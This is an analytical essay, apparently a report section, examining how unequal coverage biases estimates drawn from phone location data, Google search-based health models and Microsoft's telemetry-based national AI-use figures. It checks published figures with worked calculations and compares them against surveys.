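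The comparison with income doesn't show that travel estimates are wrong, because an analyst can give every person equal weight, however many points they produce. The more serious problem is that heavy and light users go to different places. The tenth of New York users who produced the most data made far fewer trips in Manhattan, and far more on Staten Island, than the tenth who produced the least. If an analyst pools all the trips, Staten Island will count for too much.

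Equal weights would reduce that distortion, but they can't restore trips that a light user's phone never recorded. For this reason, den Nijs and colleagues argue that reweighting groups by poststratification can't fix this type of bias. They seem right about the missing trips, because counting a recorded trip three times only helps if the unrecorded trips were similar.

The team also modelled how the typical user's number of location points varied with the make-up of a neighbourhood. High poverty lowered the prediction by up to 14.5% in Phoenix but only 4.9% in San Jose. A large share of Black residents lowered it by up to 16.4% in Los Angeles and 1.4% in San Jose. A high share of graduates raised it by up to 24.6% in San Antonio but lowered it by up to 7% in New York. These effects are modest compared with the differences between individuals, and we can't tell from neighbourhood averages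 whether poor residents themselves leave fewer points. But the effects vary so much between cities that a correction developed in one could be wrong for another. Models trained on nine cities generally predicted the tenth less well than a model trained on that city alone.

### Santiago's missing rich

Santiago appears to be an exception to the pattern in most of these cases, where phone data seem to overrepresent the rich. In *Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates using multilevel regression*, Ferres and Gauvin (2026) analysed voice-call records for May to July 2016 from Movistar, which had 32% of Chile's mobile market. They kept only customers who averaged at least one call a day.

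They measured travel by the radius of gyration, which is roughly how far a person's recorded locations lie from their average location (exactly, the square root of the average squared distance). Someone with half their records at home and half at a workplace 20 km away has a radius of 10 km.

| Socioeconomic group | Share of phone records' users | Share of census population | Average radius in phone data | Model's corrected radius |
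|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC1 (richest) | 14.4% | 31.1% | 27.4 km | 20.2 km |
| C2 | 23.1% | 15.7% | 25.2 km | 21.9 km |
| C3 | 26.7% | 25.0% | 24.0 km | 21.5 km |
| D | 30.0% | 23.6% | 23.1 km | 19.6 km |
| E (poorest) | 5.7% | 4.6% | 21.5 km | 14.4 km |
| Everyone | | | 24.2 km | 20.2 km |

The richest group's share of users was less than half its share of the population. Chile had more mobile subscriptions than people, so requiring a phone excluded almost nobody. Inclusion depended on choosing this operator and still making voice calls every day. Richer people may have preferred a rival operator or switched to WhatsApp sooner, but the study doesn't test either explanation.

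The size of the shortfall is open to some doubt. The operator grouped customers using salary information, while the population shares come from a census index of neighbourhoods, so the same person could be in C2 by one method and ABC1 by the other. In addition, Ferres and Gauvin found that districts with more lower-income residents had lower coverage, which seems inconsistent with the finding that the richest people were the most likely to be missing.

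The researchers corrected the travel estimate using multilevel regression and poststratification. The regression predicts travel for each combination of group and gender in each of Santiago's 47 communes, and accounts for the month and weekends. Where a commune has few users, the model pulls its estimate towards the average for all communes, so a handful of people can't produce an extreme result. Poststratification then weights the predictions by how many people of each type the census implies for each district. The correction lowered the average radius from 24.2 to 20.2 km, or about 17%.

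That reduction looks like a measure of how much the phone data exaggerated travel, but a calculation with the published figures suggests otherwise. Weighting the uncorrected distances by each group's share of users gives:

0.144 × 27.4 + 0.231 × 25.2 + 0.267 × 24.0 + 0.300 × 23.1 + 0.057 × 21.5 ≈ 24.3 km

Replacing these shares with the census shares gives:

0.311 × 27.4 + 0.157 × 25.2 + 0.250 × 24.0 + 0.236 × 23.1 + 0.046 × 21.5 ≈ 24.9 km

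The estimate rises by 0.6 km because the group that was missing travels the farthest. Reweighting the five groups therefore can't explain a fall of 4 km.

Most of the fall probably comes from a change in the type of average. The model predicts the average logarithm of the radius and converts it back to kilometres, which gives a geometric mean. For two people with radii of 5 and 45 km, the ordinary mean is 25 km but the geometric mean is 15 km. If the logarithms are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the ordinary mean equals the geometric mean multiplied by e^(s²/2). An s of only 0.6 would account for the entire gap between 20.2 and 24.2 km.

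The other results fit this explanation. Changing the weights between groups wouldn't change any group's own average, yet the estimates fell for all five groups and in 46 of the 47 communes. Weighting the model's corrected distances by either set of shares gives about 20.4 km, so the mix of groups hardly matters. The mix of districts may matter more, but the published figures don't isolate its effect. The 17% is therefore not an estimate of coverage bias. Ferres and Gauvin acknowledge that their comparison combines reweighting with the change of average and shouldn't count as a purely demographic correction.

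Another version of the model, meant for researchers who don't know customers' incomes, predicts travel from location but not from group or gender. It gave a similar overall radius of 19.4 km, but its estimate for the poorest group was 18.2 km, compared with 14.4 km in the full model. Neither version was checked against a travel survey, so it isn't certain which is more accurate.

### The assumption behind reweighting

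Even when calculated correctly, reweighting assumes that the people in the data resemble the missing people in the same group. It changes how much a group counts towards the total but not the group's own average. Suppose a country has 1,000 poor rural women, and the 200 with phones make 6 trips a month each while the other 800 make 3. The true average is 3.6, but an analyst who weights the 200 up to represent all 1,000 still gets 6. Groups with the lowest coverage also receive the largest weights, and their few recorded members may be the least typical of their group.

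Hosner and colleagues test this assumption most directly. Across the three countries, phone users and non-users differed significantly on 13 of 15 measures of mobility, and on 12 after the researchers controlled for region and sociodemographic characteristics. The controls explained part of the gap, so weighting by the same characteristics should reduce the bias but would not remove it. How much would remain is unclear, because the paper reports which differences were significant after the controls but not how large they were. With as many as 30,000 respondents in a country, even a small difference can be statistically significant.

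A smaller study in Namibia also found differences within groups. Blake, Hazel and colleagues (2023), in *Disparities in mobile phone ownership reflect inequities in access to healthcare*, interviewed people at two remote settlements, where 48% of men and 16% of women owned a phone. Phone owners had visited 3.5 destinations in the past year, compared with 2.6 for non-owners. Owners also had shorter journeys to care, averaging 3.8 hours compared with 5.7. Among women alone, owners had still visited more places, and among men alone, owners still had shorter journeys to care. Giving women more weight in the data would therefore leave some of the bias. The sample had only 41 phone owners, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain.

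The Ugandan evidence is less direct because the phone records did not include customers' education or income. Weighting by wealth and place could remove some of the gap between smartphone and basic phone users. But the evidence does show that the assumption can fail at a particular moment. Weights that made smartphone users' travel match everyone's in February could still exaggerate the fall in travel once the lockdown began.

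A correction requires some information about people outside the data. In Ghana, Hosner and colleagues collected this information by adding questions to a household survey already under way, which is probably much cheaper than starting a new one.

### When the bias changes the answer

Some uses of phone location data can tolerate considerable bias. *The impact of biases in mobile phone ownership*, by Wesolowski, Eagle and colleagues, examined the movements of nearly 15 million people in Kenya over a year. *Time-aggregated mobile phone mobility data are sufficient for modelling influenza spread*, a study of Bangladesh, cites that work as evidence that mobility estimates can be robust to differences in phone ownership. The Bangladesh study acknowledges that phone data probably overestimate travel, because wealthier people travel more and are more likely to own phones. But if the overestimate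 is the same everywhere, a simulated epidemic will spread too quickly but still reach towns in the right order. Ghana's district figures are a reason to check whether the overestimate is uniform before assuming that it is.

In Bangladesh, the choice of dataset greatly changed how fast a simulated disease spread. *Bias in mobility datasets drives divergence in modeled outbreak dynamics* (Chin, Johansson and colleagues, 2025) compared records from three phone operators with about 100 million subscriptions to location data from Meta. Meta's users were concentrated in the capital, Dhaka, and in richer, more urban districts. On an average day, 1% of people in Meta's data left their district, compared with 3%, 7% and 14% in the three operators' records. Meta calculates movement differently, so differences in who its users are do not explain the whole gap.

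In a respiratory outbreak simulated with Meta's data, the disease spread from Dhaka to between 4 and 8 of the country's 64 districts within 30 days. With records from the operator whose customers travelled most, it reached nearly all 64 unless it was barely contagious. The final number of infections was similar with every source. The bias would therefore matter little for forecasting total cases, but a great deal for deciding which districts need vaccines first.

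The team used the three operators' combined records as its benchmark. For outbreaks that began in Dhaka or Chittagong, a gravity model, which estimates travel only from the populations of two places and the distance between them, matched this benchmark more closely than Meta's data did. The benchmark leaves out people without phones. It also favours the operator whose results matched it best, because that operator had about 64 million subscribers in 2017 and probably supplied much of the combined data.

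Facebook data does not always show too little travel. *Comparing and integrating human mobility data sources for measles transmission modeling* found that in Zambia, Facebook and phone data generally showed more people leaving their district than surveys did.

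## Google search and map data in health predictions

Phone data can help forecast where a disease will spread. Search data seemed to offer an even earlier signal, because people with flu often look up their symptoms before they see a doctor. In 2008 Google launched Google Flu Trends, which used searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. The CDC's official figures took about two weeks to appear.

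### How Google Flu Trends went wrong

According to *The Parable of Google Flu*, a 2014 analysis in *Science*, Google's engineers chose, from 50 million search terms, those that best fitted 1,152 official data points. With so many candidates, some terms will fit by chance or because they also peak in winter. The engineers removed obvious cases, such as searches about high school basketball, but the flu-tracking system still missed the 2009 H1N1 pandemic, which began outside the usual flu season.

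Google then updated the model, but by early 2013 its estimates were more than double the CDC's. David Lazer, who co-wrote the *Science* analysis, says they were 130% too high at that winter's peak. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

Alarming news coverage may have led healthy people to search for flu, but it can't easily explain two years of errors in Google Flu Trends. Lazer and his co-authors suspected that changes to the search engine contributed. In 2011 Google began suggesting additional search terms, and in 2012 it began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever and cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. The evidence is circumstantial, since Google never published the search terms that Flu Trends used.

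Suppose people make 10 flu searches for every flu-related doctor visit in the training years, so the model estimates visits by dividing searches by 10. If a new Google feature raises this to 20 searches per visit, 1,000 visits produce 20,000 searches and the model estimates 2,000 visits. This can happen even if everyone uses Google, because the error comes from a change in users' behaviour. Recent official figures can correct it. A model that combined Google's estimates with earlier CDC data and adjusted for its own recent errors had about half the average error of Google Flu Trends, and a quarter less error than a model using only the earlier CDC data. Google later took Flu Trends offline.

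### Turning a place into 330 numbers

Google's newer model, which doesn't target any one disease, produces a list of 330 numbers, called an embedding, for each place. Researchers can use these numbers as features in their own models. *General Geospatial Inference with a Population Dynamics Foundation Model* (Agarwal, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduced the model. Since 2025 it has been part of Google Earth AI, a family of models for geographic data.

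The first American version used these inputs for each postal code:

| Input | What it measures | Share of the embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Searches | How often people make each of 1,000 common searches | 128 numbers |
| Maps and place visits | How many places there are in each of 1,192 categories, such as health care facilities, and how busy they are | 128 numbers |
| Weather and air quality | Temperature, rainfall, wind, pollutants | 74 numbers |

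A neural network compresses the inputs into the 330 numbers and then reconstructs the inputs from them. Training reduces the reconstruction errors, so the numbers have to preserve the main differences between places. This step needs no health data. A researcher who knows the diabetes rate in some places can then train a simple model to predict it elsewhere from the 330 numbers.

In American counties that the researchers held back for testing, the embeddings explained an average of 73% of the variance between postal codes in 21 health measures, compared with 37% for interpolation from nearby places. In states held back for testing, the embeddings explained 58%. However, the health measures were estimates from a CDC model that uses census data. The embeddings may therefore have scored well partly by reproducing census characteristics, which is easier than detecting illness.

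### Why the numbers don't show who supplied them

Google counts searches by place, not by the age, sex or income of the person searching. The 2024 version also scales each postal code's search counts to add up to 100, which preserves each search's share of the total but discards the number of searches. Suppose two districts each have 10,000 residents, of whom 8,000 use Google in the first and 2,000 in the second. If 1% of the searches in each district are for a clinic, both get a value of 1 for that search, even though it covers 80% of residents in the first district and only 20% in the second.

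The choice of searches can also leave people out. A search had to occur at least 20 times in a postal code within a month, and the team kept the 1,000 searches that appeared in the most postal codes. Searches in a minority language could easily fail both tests. The team had no search data for areas with fewer than 1,000 people or smaller than 3 square kilometres. It also dropped postal codes that lacked data for over 98% of the searches. The 28,000 postal codes that remained contain more than 95% of the population, but the missing ones are probably more rural than average.

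Compression then mixes all of this together. As Muslim, Slobodkin and colleagues (2026) note in *Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models*, no single number in an embedding has a clear meaning, and users can trace it only to a type of input. A researcher could remove the 128 numbers derived from searches to see how much they contribute, but could not tell whether the searches came mostly from young or old people. Aggregation protects the privacy of people who search for symptoms, but it also prevents outsiders from checking who is missing from the data.

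### Heart deaths in American counties

In October 2026, Muslim and colleagues evaluated the embeddings in five case studies, with stronger safeguards than many earlier tests of platform data. They tested several models on later periods and one on states absent from its training data. They also published results unfavorable to the embeddings. Many of them work for Google and own its shares, but outside researchers led or helped lead every case study.

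One study used two tasks to compare how well the embeddings and ten census measures, such as age, income and unemployment, could estimate deaths from cardiovascular disease in 3,091 counties. In the first task, the researchers hid the death counts of a fifth of the counties and estimated them from the others. In the second, they estimated every county's deaths in 2023 from the records for 2013–2022. The table gives the average error in deaths per county for the type of model that did best on each task.

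| Information added to the basic model | Counties with no death records | Counties with past records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 26.2 |
| Census measures | 42.1 | 19.1 |
| Google embeddings | 45.0 | 18.7 |
| Both | 47.8 | 18.5 |

Only the census measures produced a statistically significant improvement in the first task. In the second, the embeddings did about as well as the census measures. The embeddings may compare more favorably in practice, because the test used census data from 2019–2023, which an agency estimating deaths in 2023 would not yet have had. But in a different type of model, which started with an error of 24.0, neither source helped on its own.

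The death counts also record where people died, not where they lived. A county with a large hospital will have more deaths, and Google's map data include hospitals. Some of the improvement could therefore come from locating hospitals rather than people at risk.

### Dengue forecasts in Mexico

In Mexico, the researchers forecast monthly dengue cases in 2,457 municipalities from January 2020 to August 2025. Their basic model already used past cases, weather and population. They trained a second model to predict its errors from the embeddings, then used those predictions to correct the forecasts.

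The correction improved the average one-month forecast, but only 1,170 municipalities (47.6%) had better forecasts and the median municipality did slightly worse. The average improved because improvements in the error score totalled 17.6 points, while deteriorations totalled 5.1. The correction helped 65–72% of municipalities with active dengue, depending on the number of cases, but only 39% in months with no reported cases.

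This could be a good tradeoff, since an accurate forecast matters more during an outbreak. But the researchers sorted the forecasts by how many cases later occurred, which a health agency can't know in advance, so it would have to accept the worse forecasts for quiet places to get the better ones elsewhere. Some places with no reported cases may also have had unrecorded dengue.

The forecasts used a single set of embeddings from October 2023 for the whole period. A set from October 2025 gave almost the same improvement, so the embeddings seem to capture lasting features of each place. Later changes in search behaviour don't affect a fixed set, so it can't go wrong the way Google Flu Trends did. But it can't detect new developments, and Muslim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown a benefit from monthly updates.

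In *Earth AI*, Bell, Aides and colleagues (2025) estimated the share of emergency department visits due to flu, COVID-19 and the respiratory virus RSV in ten American states held out from training. Embeddings from the same month as the visits generally gave smaller errors than embeddings from July 2023, especially in autumn and winter. An agency that relied on monthly updates would need to keep checking them against official figures, since a change to Google's search engine could alter the embeddings even if disease levels stayed the same.

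It is also unclear how far ahead the embeddings improve predictions. In Mexico they brought no clear overall improvement at three or six months, while in the cholera study below they helped at four and eight weeks but not at one or two. Muslim and colleagues suggest that the embeddings may generally help one to two months ahead. A study of dengue in Brazil, summarised by Bell and colleagues, casts doubt on this, because the embeddings raised the variance that one model explained from 50% to 69% at six months and from 46% to 66% at twelve.

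### Cholera in the Democratic Republic of the Congo

The cholera study tried to predict outbreaks in 403 health zones of the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). It defined an outbreak as at least 100 suspected cases within three weeks in a previously quiet zone. The researchers trained the models on data from before November 2023 and tested them on the next 89 weeks.

Response teams can send supplies to only a few places, so the researchers checked how many of the five zones with the highest predicted risk went on to have an outbreak. With an eight-week horizon, the share rose from 0.356 (1.78 zones a week) using past cases alone to 0.420 (2.10 zones a week) with the embeddings. The same outbreak can count as a correct prediction in several consecutive weeks, so this gain doesn't mean that an extra outbreak was predicted every three weeks. With a one-week horizon, the list was slightly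 less accurate with the embeddings, though the difference could be chance.

The gains were largest in the 15 endemic zones, which had reported cases in at least half of the weeks before the test. The share of correct predictions at eight weeks rose from 0.333 to 0.398 in these zones. In the 340 zones with sporadic cholera, it went from 0.244 to 0.254, indistinguishable from no change. At four weeks, a broader measure of ranking improved by about 12% in both groups, but the result for sporadic zones narrowly missed statistical significance.

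The records did not distinguish a week without cases from a week without a report, so the researchers treated both as zero. If fighting stopped a clinic from reporting a real outbreak, the test would count a correct warning as a false alarm. Poorly connected zones may well report less reliably, and errors there would be the hardest to detect.

We also can't tell whether the improvement came from search data or from data on weather, roads or health facilities. Each zone's embedding stayed the same throughout, so the model could also have used it as a label for the zone and learned which zones often have outbreaks. Past case totals already supply much of that information, but testing the model with random numbers assigned to each zone in place of the embeddings would help rule this out.

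### Postpartum depression among American mothers

The depression study did make such a comparison, using survey answers from 332,970 mothers who gave birth between 2012 and 2021. The researchers registered their analysis plan and set aside the test data before training any model. The basic model used each mother's state, education, smoking, weight and marital status. The new model replaced the state with an embedding for the urban or rural part of that state.

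Adding the embeddings raised the model's chance of ranking a mother with depressive symptoms above one without them only from about 62.2% to 62.4%. In states outside the training data, the gain was 0.4 percentage points, and the real embeddings did better than random ones. The gain disappeared for births in 2020–21, after the training period. Adding each mother's household income and whether Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, had paid for the delivery improved the ranking far more. The embeddings recovered only 15% of that improvement.

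Adding the embeddings closed none of the 21 accuracy gaps that the team examined between groups defined by race, ethnicity and urban or rural residence. When the researchers set the threshold to detect 80% of all cases, the models detected fewer than half of the cases among Asian mothers, with or without the embeddings. This is unsurprising, since the data covered only 87 locations and everyone in a location received the same 330 numbers. The embeddings can raise or lower the predicted risk for a whole location, but they cannot distinguish between mothers within it.

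The embeddings did change which places received attention. If a programme followed up the 20% of mothers with the highest predicted risk, the embeddings would help it find about 5,600 more rural cases a year, but would also produce 23,500 more false alarms among rural mothers. If the threshold were instead set to detect 80% of cases, the embeddings would cause the programme to miss 1,700 more rural cases but raise 17,700 fewer false alarms. The study also projected these effects to other world regions, but the projections assume that American patterns hold there, and it had no foreign data to test this.

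### Places with little internet use

The embeddings would be most valuable where official data are scarce, but many of those places also have few internet users. In the DRC, where 19.7% of people used the internet in 2024, Google had to pool six months of searches to get enough data. There was also too little data to train the usual neural network, so the team compressed the data with a simpler method. Monthly updates, which are supposed to be an advantage over slow surveys, are hardest to produce in places with so few internet users.

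Agarwal and colleagues suggest that map data could compensate where fewer people are online. This is plausible for roads and clinics, but the measure of how busy places are comes from mobility data, so it may have the gaps described earlier for smartphone location data.

Accuracy varies between countries. Bell and colleagues extended the embeddings to 17 countries and tested how well they predicted elevation, night lights, population density and tree cover in regions held out from training. The embeddings explained an average of 92% of the variance in the United States and 63% in Nigeria, the lowest of the 17. For population density alone, they explained 88% and 52%. Low connectivity may be part of the reason, but the average for India was 90%, and the size and number of regions also differ between countries.

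Malawi is a more direct test of health predictions because only about 15% of people there use the internet. Metz, Haggard and colleagues tried to predict 15 indicators across 552 areas served by health facilities (*Application and Validation of Geospatial Foundation Model Data*, 2025). They compared Google's embeddings with similar ones from satellite images and phone records. For 13 of the 15 indicators, at least one embedding-based model beat interpolation from nearby areas. A model using all three sources explained 57% of the variance in new HIV cases and 47% in child vaccinations.

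Some of this success comes from predicting where more people live, since almost all counts are higher in larger populations. The combined model explained 34% of the variance in the number of tuberculosis cases but only 4% of the variance in cases per resident. Interpolation predicted the share of HIV patients whose treatment was not suppressing the virus better than any embedding did.

The study also left out facilities with many missing reports, or zeros in at least three-quarters of their reports. After these exclusions, only 227 of the 552 areas had usable data on malnutrition, which the models predicted poorly. Metz and colleagues warn that the excluded facilities may differ from the rest. If they tend to be in the least connected areas, the results describe the places where prediction is easiest.

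### Testing accuracy by connectivity

A model's average error can fall even as its predictions get worse for some people. Suppose a model has an average error of 10 in 80 well-connected districts and 15 in 20 poorly connected ones, or 11 overall. A new model has average errors of 8 and 18. The overall average falls to 10, but the gap between the two groups doubles from 5 to 10.

The heart study measured its average error in numbers of deaths, so large counties dominate the result. At the national death rate, a county of 10,000 people has about 27 cardiovascular deaths a year and a county of a million has about 2,700. An error of 10 deaths adds the same amount to the average in either county, though it is serious in the small one and trivial in the large one.

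*Socioeconomic bias in influenza surveillance* (Scarpino, Scott and colleagues, 2020), a study of Google Flu Trends, predicted flu hospitalisations a week ahead in 305 ZIP codes around Dallas and Fort Worth. It divided the ZIP codes into four groups by poverty and fitted a separate model to each. The table shows the typical error per million residents.

| Data used | Least poor quarter | Poorest quarter | Whole area |
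|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from doctors | 1.69 | 5.12 | 2.22 |
| Google Flu Trends | 1.38 | 2.68 | 1.74 |
| Both | 1.42 | 2.75 | 1.74 |

Search data improved predictions most for the poorest quarter, but the error there was still nearly twice as large as in the least poor quarter. Scarpino and colleagues suspect that poor people are underrepresented in the data, but they could not see who had made the searches. The error may also be larger because hospitalisation rates were two to three times higher in the poorest quarter, and larger counts usually vary more. If admissions vary randomly around their expected number, a model that is equally good for both quarters would have an error 1.4 to 1.7 times as large in the poorest, which could explain much of the gap, but perhaps not all.

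Nobody has published a similar breakdown by internet use for the 2026 case studies. Producing one for the heart and dengue studies should be fairly easy, because American and Mexican census data include home internet access. Researchers could sort counties or municipalities into four groups by the share of homes online, then compare the errors with and without the embeddings in each group. They should report errors both as absolute numbers and as a share of cases, and compare rural places with other rural places so that they don't mistake an effect of remoteness for one of connectivity. Repeating the test without the 128 search numbers would show whether searches help or harm predictions where few people are online.

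If the embeddings reduced errors in well-connected places but increased them elsewhere, an agency could keep its old model where errors increased. In the DRC, the comparison would have to start with zones that report regularly, because a model that predicts no cholera will look accurate wherever nobody reports it. Equal accuracy across places would not show that the predictions work equally well for offline people in each place. Testing that requires health records or surveys that include both internet users and non-users.

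## Microsoft's estimates of national AI use from Windows computers

Governments and companies want to know how many people in each country use AI, but few countries have surveyed their residents about it. Microsoft estimates the number from telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker. The data comes mostly from Windows computers. Microsoft's measure, the AI User Share, is the percentage of people aged 15 to 64 who use tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Microsoft's Copilot.

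The latest estimates are for the second quarter of 2026. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that they were released on 21 September and cover 147 economies. According to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*, 18.8% of the world's working-age population used AI, with 28.8% in the richer "Global North" and 16.2% in the "Global South". The United Arab Emirates ranked first with 73.3%. The Thai news site RYT9 (2026) reports 49.6% for France and 13.4% for Thailand. Microsoft observes only a minority of the people concerned and estimates the rest with a formula, so these figures are not counts, even though they are given to one decimal place.

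### From Windows users to a whole country

Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, set out the formula, which they developed at Microsoft's AI for Good Lab:

AI User Share = share of Windows users who use AI × computer access × mobile factor

For the first factor, the team finds the share of active Windows users who visit any of 19 AI services.

For computer access, it takes the number of active Windows devices in a country and divides by Windows' market share, which gives an estimate of all PCs and tablets. It then divides by the working-age population. Since some people have more than one device, this ratio can exceed 1, so the team rescales it:

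computer access = 0.1 + 0.9 × (country's ratio − lowest ratio) / (90th-percentile ratio − lowest ratio)

A country at the 90th percentile, the level that only a tenth of countries exceed, gets a value of 1, as if everyone there had a computer. The country with the fewest computers gets 0.1. The value measures a country's position relative to others, but the formula uses it as the share of people with a computer.

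Microsoft uses web traffic to estimate how many people use AI on phones. If a country's phones generate 1.5 times as much web traffic as its computers, Microsoft assumes that 1.5 times as many people use AI on phones as on computers. It then subtracts the people who use AI on both, assuming that AI use on phones and AI use on computers are statistically independent.

Suppose 30% of a country's active Windows users use AI and the country's computer access is 0.4. Then 12% of people use AI on a computer. If the traffic ratio is 1.5, then 18% use it on a phone. Assuming the two are independent, 12% × 18%, or about 2%, do both, so the AI User Share is 12 + 18 − 2 = 28%.

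Misra and colleagues acknowledge that people who use AI on a computer are probably more likely to use it on a phone too, and they expect this to cause a slight overestimate. The overestimate could be larger, since the true share in this example would be 18% if everyone who used AI on a computer also used it on a phone.

### Choices that matter where data are thin

The team excludes anyone with less than 90 minutes of activity a month, whether or not that activity involves AI. This is sensible because people who rarely use their computer may be using AI on another device. But the team then applies the rate of AI use among active users to everyone with a computer. If 60 of 100 computer owners are active and 40% of them use AI, while only 10% of the other 40 do, the true rate is 28% but the method gives 40%. The error would be largest where many people use computers only occasionally.

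Windows users can also refuse to share diagnostic data. When a country's opt-in rate is below the global average, the team blends the country's AI-use figure with the global one. If the opt-in rate is a quarter of the average, the country's own figure gets a weight of one quarter. If 50% of its observed users use AI and the global figure is 20%, the country's estimate is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 20 = 27.5%. This reduces the risk of extreme estimates from small samples, but it also pulls the estimate for an unusual country toward the global average. Misra and colleagues say that most users opt out in parts of Europe.

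The constant of 0.1 has its greatest effect in the poorest countries. If the country with the lowest ratio in the world had 2 devices per 100 working-age people, the formula would treat it as if 10 in 100 had a computer, making its estimate about five times higher. The team added the constant because low-access countries could otherwise get "unrealistically low AI usage estimates". They may be right, since many people there go online only by phone. But they based the size of the correction on a judgement about what is realistic, not on measurements of phone use.

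For countries that rely heavily on phones, the team also checks whether the mobile traffic ratio is more than 1.8 times the region's average, and if so uses the average instead. In a region with an average of 2, the team would keep a country's ratio of 3.5 but replace a ratio of 3.7 with 2. If 3% of people in each country use AI on a computer, the first gets an AI User Share of 13% and the second 9%, even though the second relies slightly more on phones.

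Of the 147 economies, 36 have too little data or too few people for an estimate of their own, so Microsoft gives them a regional average. In Sub-Saharan Africa this applies to 29 of 41 countries. Nigeria, the continent's most populous country, has the same estimate (8.71%) as Ghana, Niger, Togo and eight others, so these figures can't show whether Nigerians use AI more than Ghanaians do.

Microsoft publishes separate estimates for Russia and Iran, but its telemetry is limited there and in parts of China. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) republishes the figures with a warning about all three countries. Even so, Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) lists Iran and Russia among the 15 economies where AI use had grown fastest since mid-2025.

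### Has the method changed?

Microsoft has published updates since the 2025 paper, first for half-years and then for quarters. Microsoft (2026) describes the estimates for the second half of 2025 as adjusted for "internet penetration", and Microsoft repeats the phrase in its report for early 2026. Both reports cite the paper for their method, but internet penetration does not appear in the paper's formula.

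Any change appears to have been small. The 2026 report gives South Korea 37.1%, up 43% since the first half of 2025. That implies an earlier figure of 25.9%, the same as the paper's. Thailand's growth of 36% also fits the paper's figure. Microsoft is therefore treating the estimates as one series. If it has added an adjustment, it hasn't explained how.

An estimate also depends on the period it covers. China's AI User Share is 15.4% in the paper's table, which averages data going back to late 2024. In the text, it is 20%, a recent three-month average from after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a popular model in January 2025.

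### A test against European surveys

The best available check on Microsoft's estimates is a survey by Eurostat, the European Union's statistics agency. According to Our World in Data's *Share of people in European countries using generative AI tools* (2026), national statistical institutes asked people aged 16 to 74 whether they had used a generative AI tool in the past three months to create content such as text, images or code. About 330,000 people in the EU took part in 2025, the first year the survey included this question.

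The table compares ten countries. The survey figures for Ireland and Greece come from Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus among EU leaders in GenAI use* (2025), Turkey's come from Euronews (2025), and the rest come from Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals*. Microsoft's figures come from the 2025 paper and run to about the middle of that year.

| Country | Eurostat survey, ages 16–74 | Microsoft estimate, ages 15–64 |
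|---|---|---|
| Norway | 56% | 45% |
| Denmark | 48% | 27% |
| Switzerland | 47% | 32% |
| Finland | 46% | 26% |
| Ireland | 45% | 42% |
| Greece | 44% | 18% |
| Bulgaria | 23% | 25% |
| Italy | 20% | 26% |
| Romania | 18% | 15% |
| Turkey | 17% | 13% |

The average difference is 11 percentage points. The rank correlation is high, at 0.82, but the list includes the countries at both ends of the survey, which are the easiest to put in order. In the middle, the estimates can be badly wrong. Danes were more than twice as likely as Italians to say they used AI, yet Microsoft's estimates for the two countries differ by a point. The gap is still about a point in its estimates for the second half of 2025, which are 28.7% for Denmark and 27.8% for Italy.

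The difference in age range doesn't explain the gaps. Across the EU, data.europa.eu reports that only 7% of people aged 65 to 74 used AI, compared with 32.7% of everyone surveyed. If this group makes up about a seventh of the sample, the rate for people under 65 is about 37%. Matching the age ranges would therefore raise the survey figures, which would widen the gap in Denmark and Greece but narrow it in Italy, where The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* (2025) gives the survey result as 19.9%. But even if people over 64 were a sixth of the Italian sample and none of them used AI, the rate for the rest would be 23.9%, still below Microsoft's estimate.

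The definitions also differ. The survey counts anyone who used AI even once in three months, so it should find more users than a measure based on active computers. That could explain a similar gap in every country, but not why Microsoft's estimate is 26 points lower than the survey's in Greece and 6 points higher in Italy. People may also misreport what they use, as some seem to have done in the vaccination surveys, but it's hard to see why Danes would exaggerate so much more than Italians.

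Blending with the global average could produce this pattern, because it pulls high and low estimates closer together. Or Danes and Greeks may use AI mostly on phones or Apple computers. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish these explanations, because Microsoft doesn't report each country's opt-in rate or the share of Windows users there who use AI.

The error affected how Misra and colleagues interpreted their estimates. They describe Denmark as underperforming for its income and suggest public sentiment, education or regulation as possible reasons. But Denmark had the highest rate of AI use in the EU in Eurostat's survey, so a Danish minister who acted on the paper might have tried to fix a problem the country didn't have.

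### Dividing by internet access

Misra and colleagues also estimate how many of the people who are already online use AI. They divide the AI User Share by the share of the population with internet access, which they take from the ITU. The results for four East African countries show what can go wrong:

| Country | AI User Share | Internet access implied by the table | AI use among people online |
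|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 6.37% | 9.6% | 66% |
| Burundi | 6.37% | 11.6% | 55% |
| Eritrea | 6.37% | 19.8% | 32% |
| Tanzania | 6.37% | 28.2% | 23% |

All four countries have the same regional average in the first column, so they differ only in internet access. A country can rise in this ranking just by having fewer people online, which is why Ugandans who are online appear to use AI three times as often as Tanzanians who are online.

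The internet figures may also be too low. Uganda had about 34 smartphones per 100 people, according to the World Bank's study of mobility there. If a third of Ugandans were online, the 66% estimate would fall to 19%. The AI User Share also describes only people aged 15 to 64, while internet access is measured across the whole population. In countries with many children who lack internet access, this makes the denominator too small and the result too high.

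The paper's main claim about connected people uses only the 111 countries with their own estimates, not the regional averages. In the 15 of these countries with the lowest internet access, AI use averages 9% of the working-age population but 23% of people online, compared with 20% of people online in the other 96. Measuring use among people online instead of the working-age population raises the figure from 12% to 34% in Zambia and from 10% to 33% in Pakistan.

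The constant of 0.1 could have created the 3-point lead. 23% is 15% higher than 20%. If a country's computer ratio lies 40% of the way from the lowest in the world to the 90th percentile, the formula gives it 0.46 instead of 0.40, which is also 15% higher. The increase is larger for countries lower on the scale. Most of the 15 countries probably are lower, although Misra and colleagues don't publish the ratios. The other countries gain from the constant too, but generally less.

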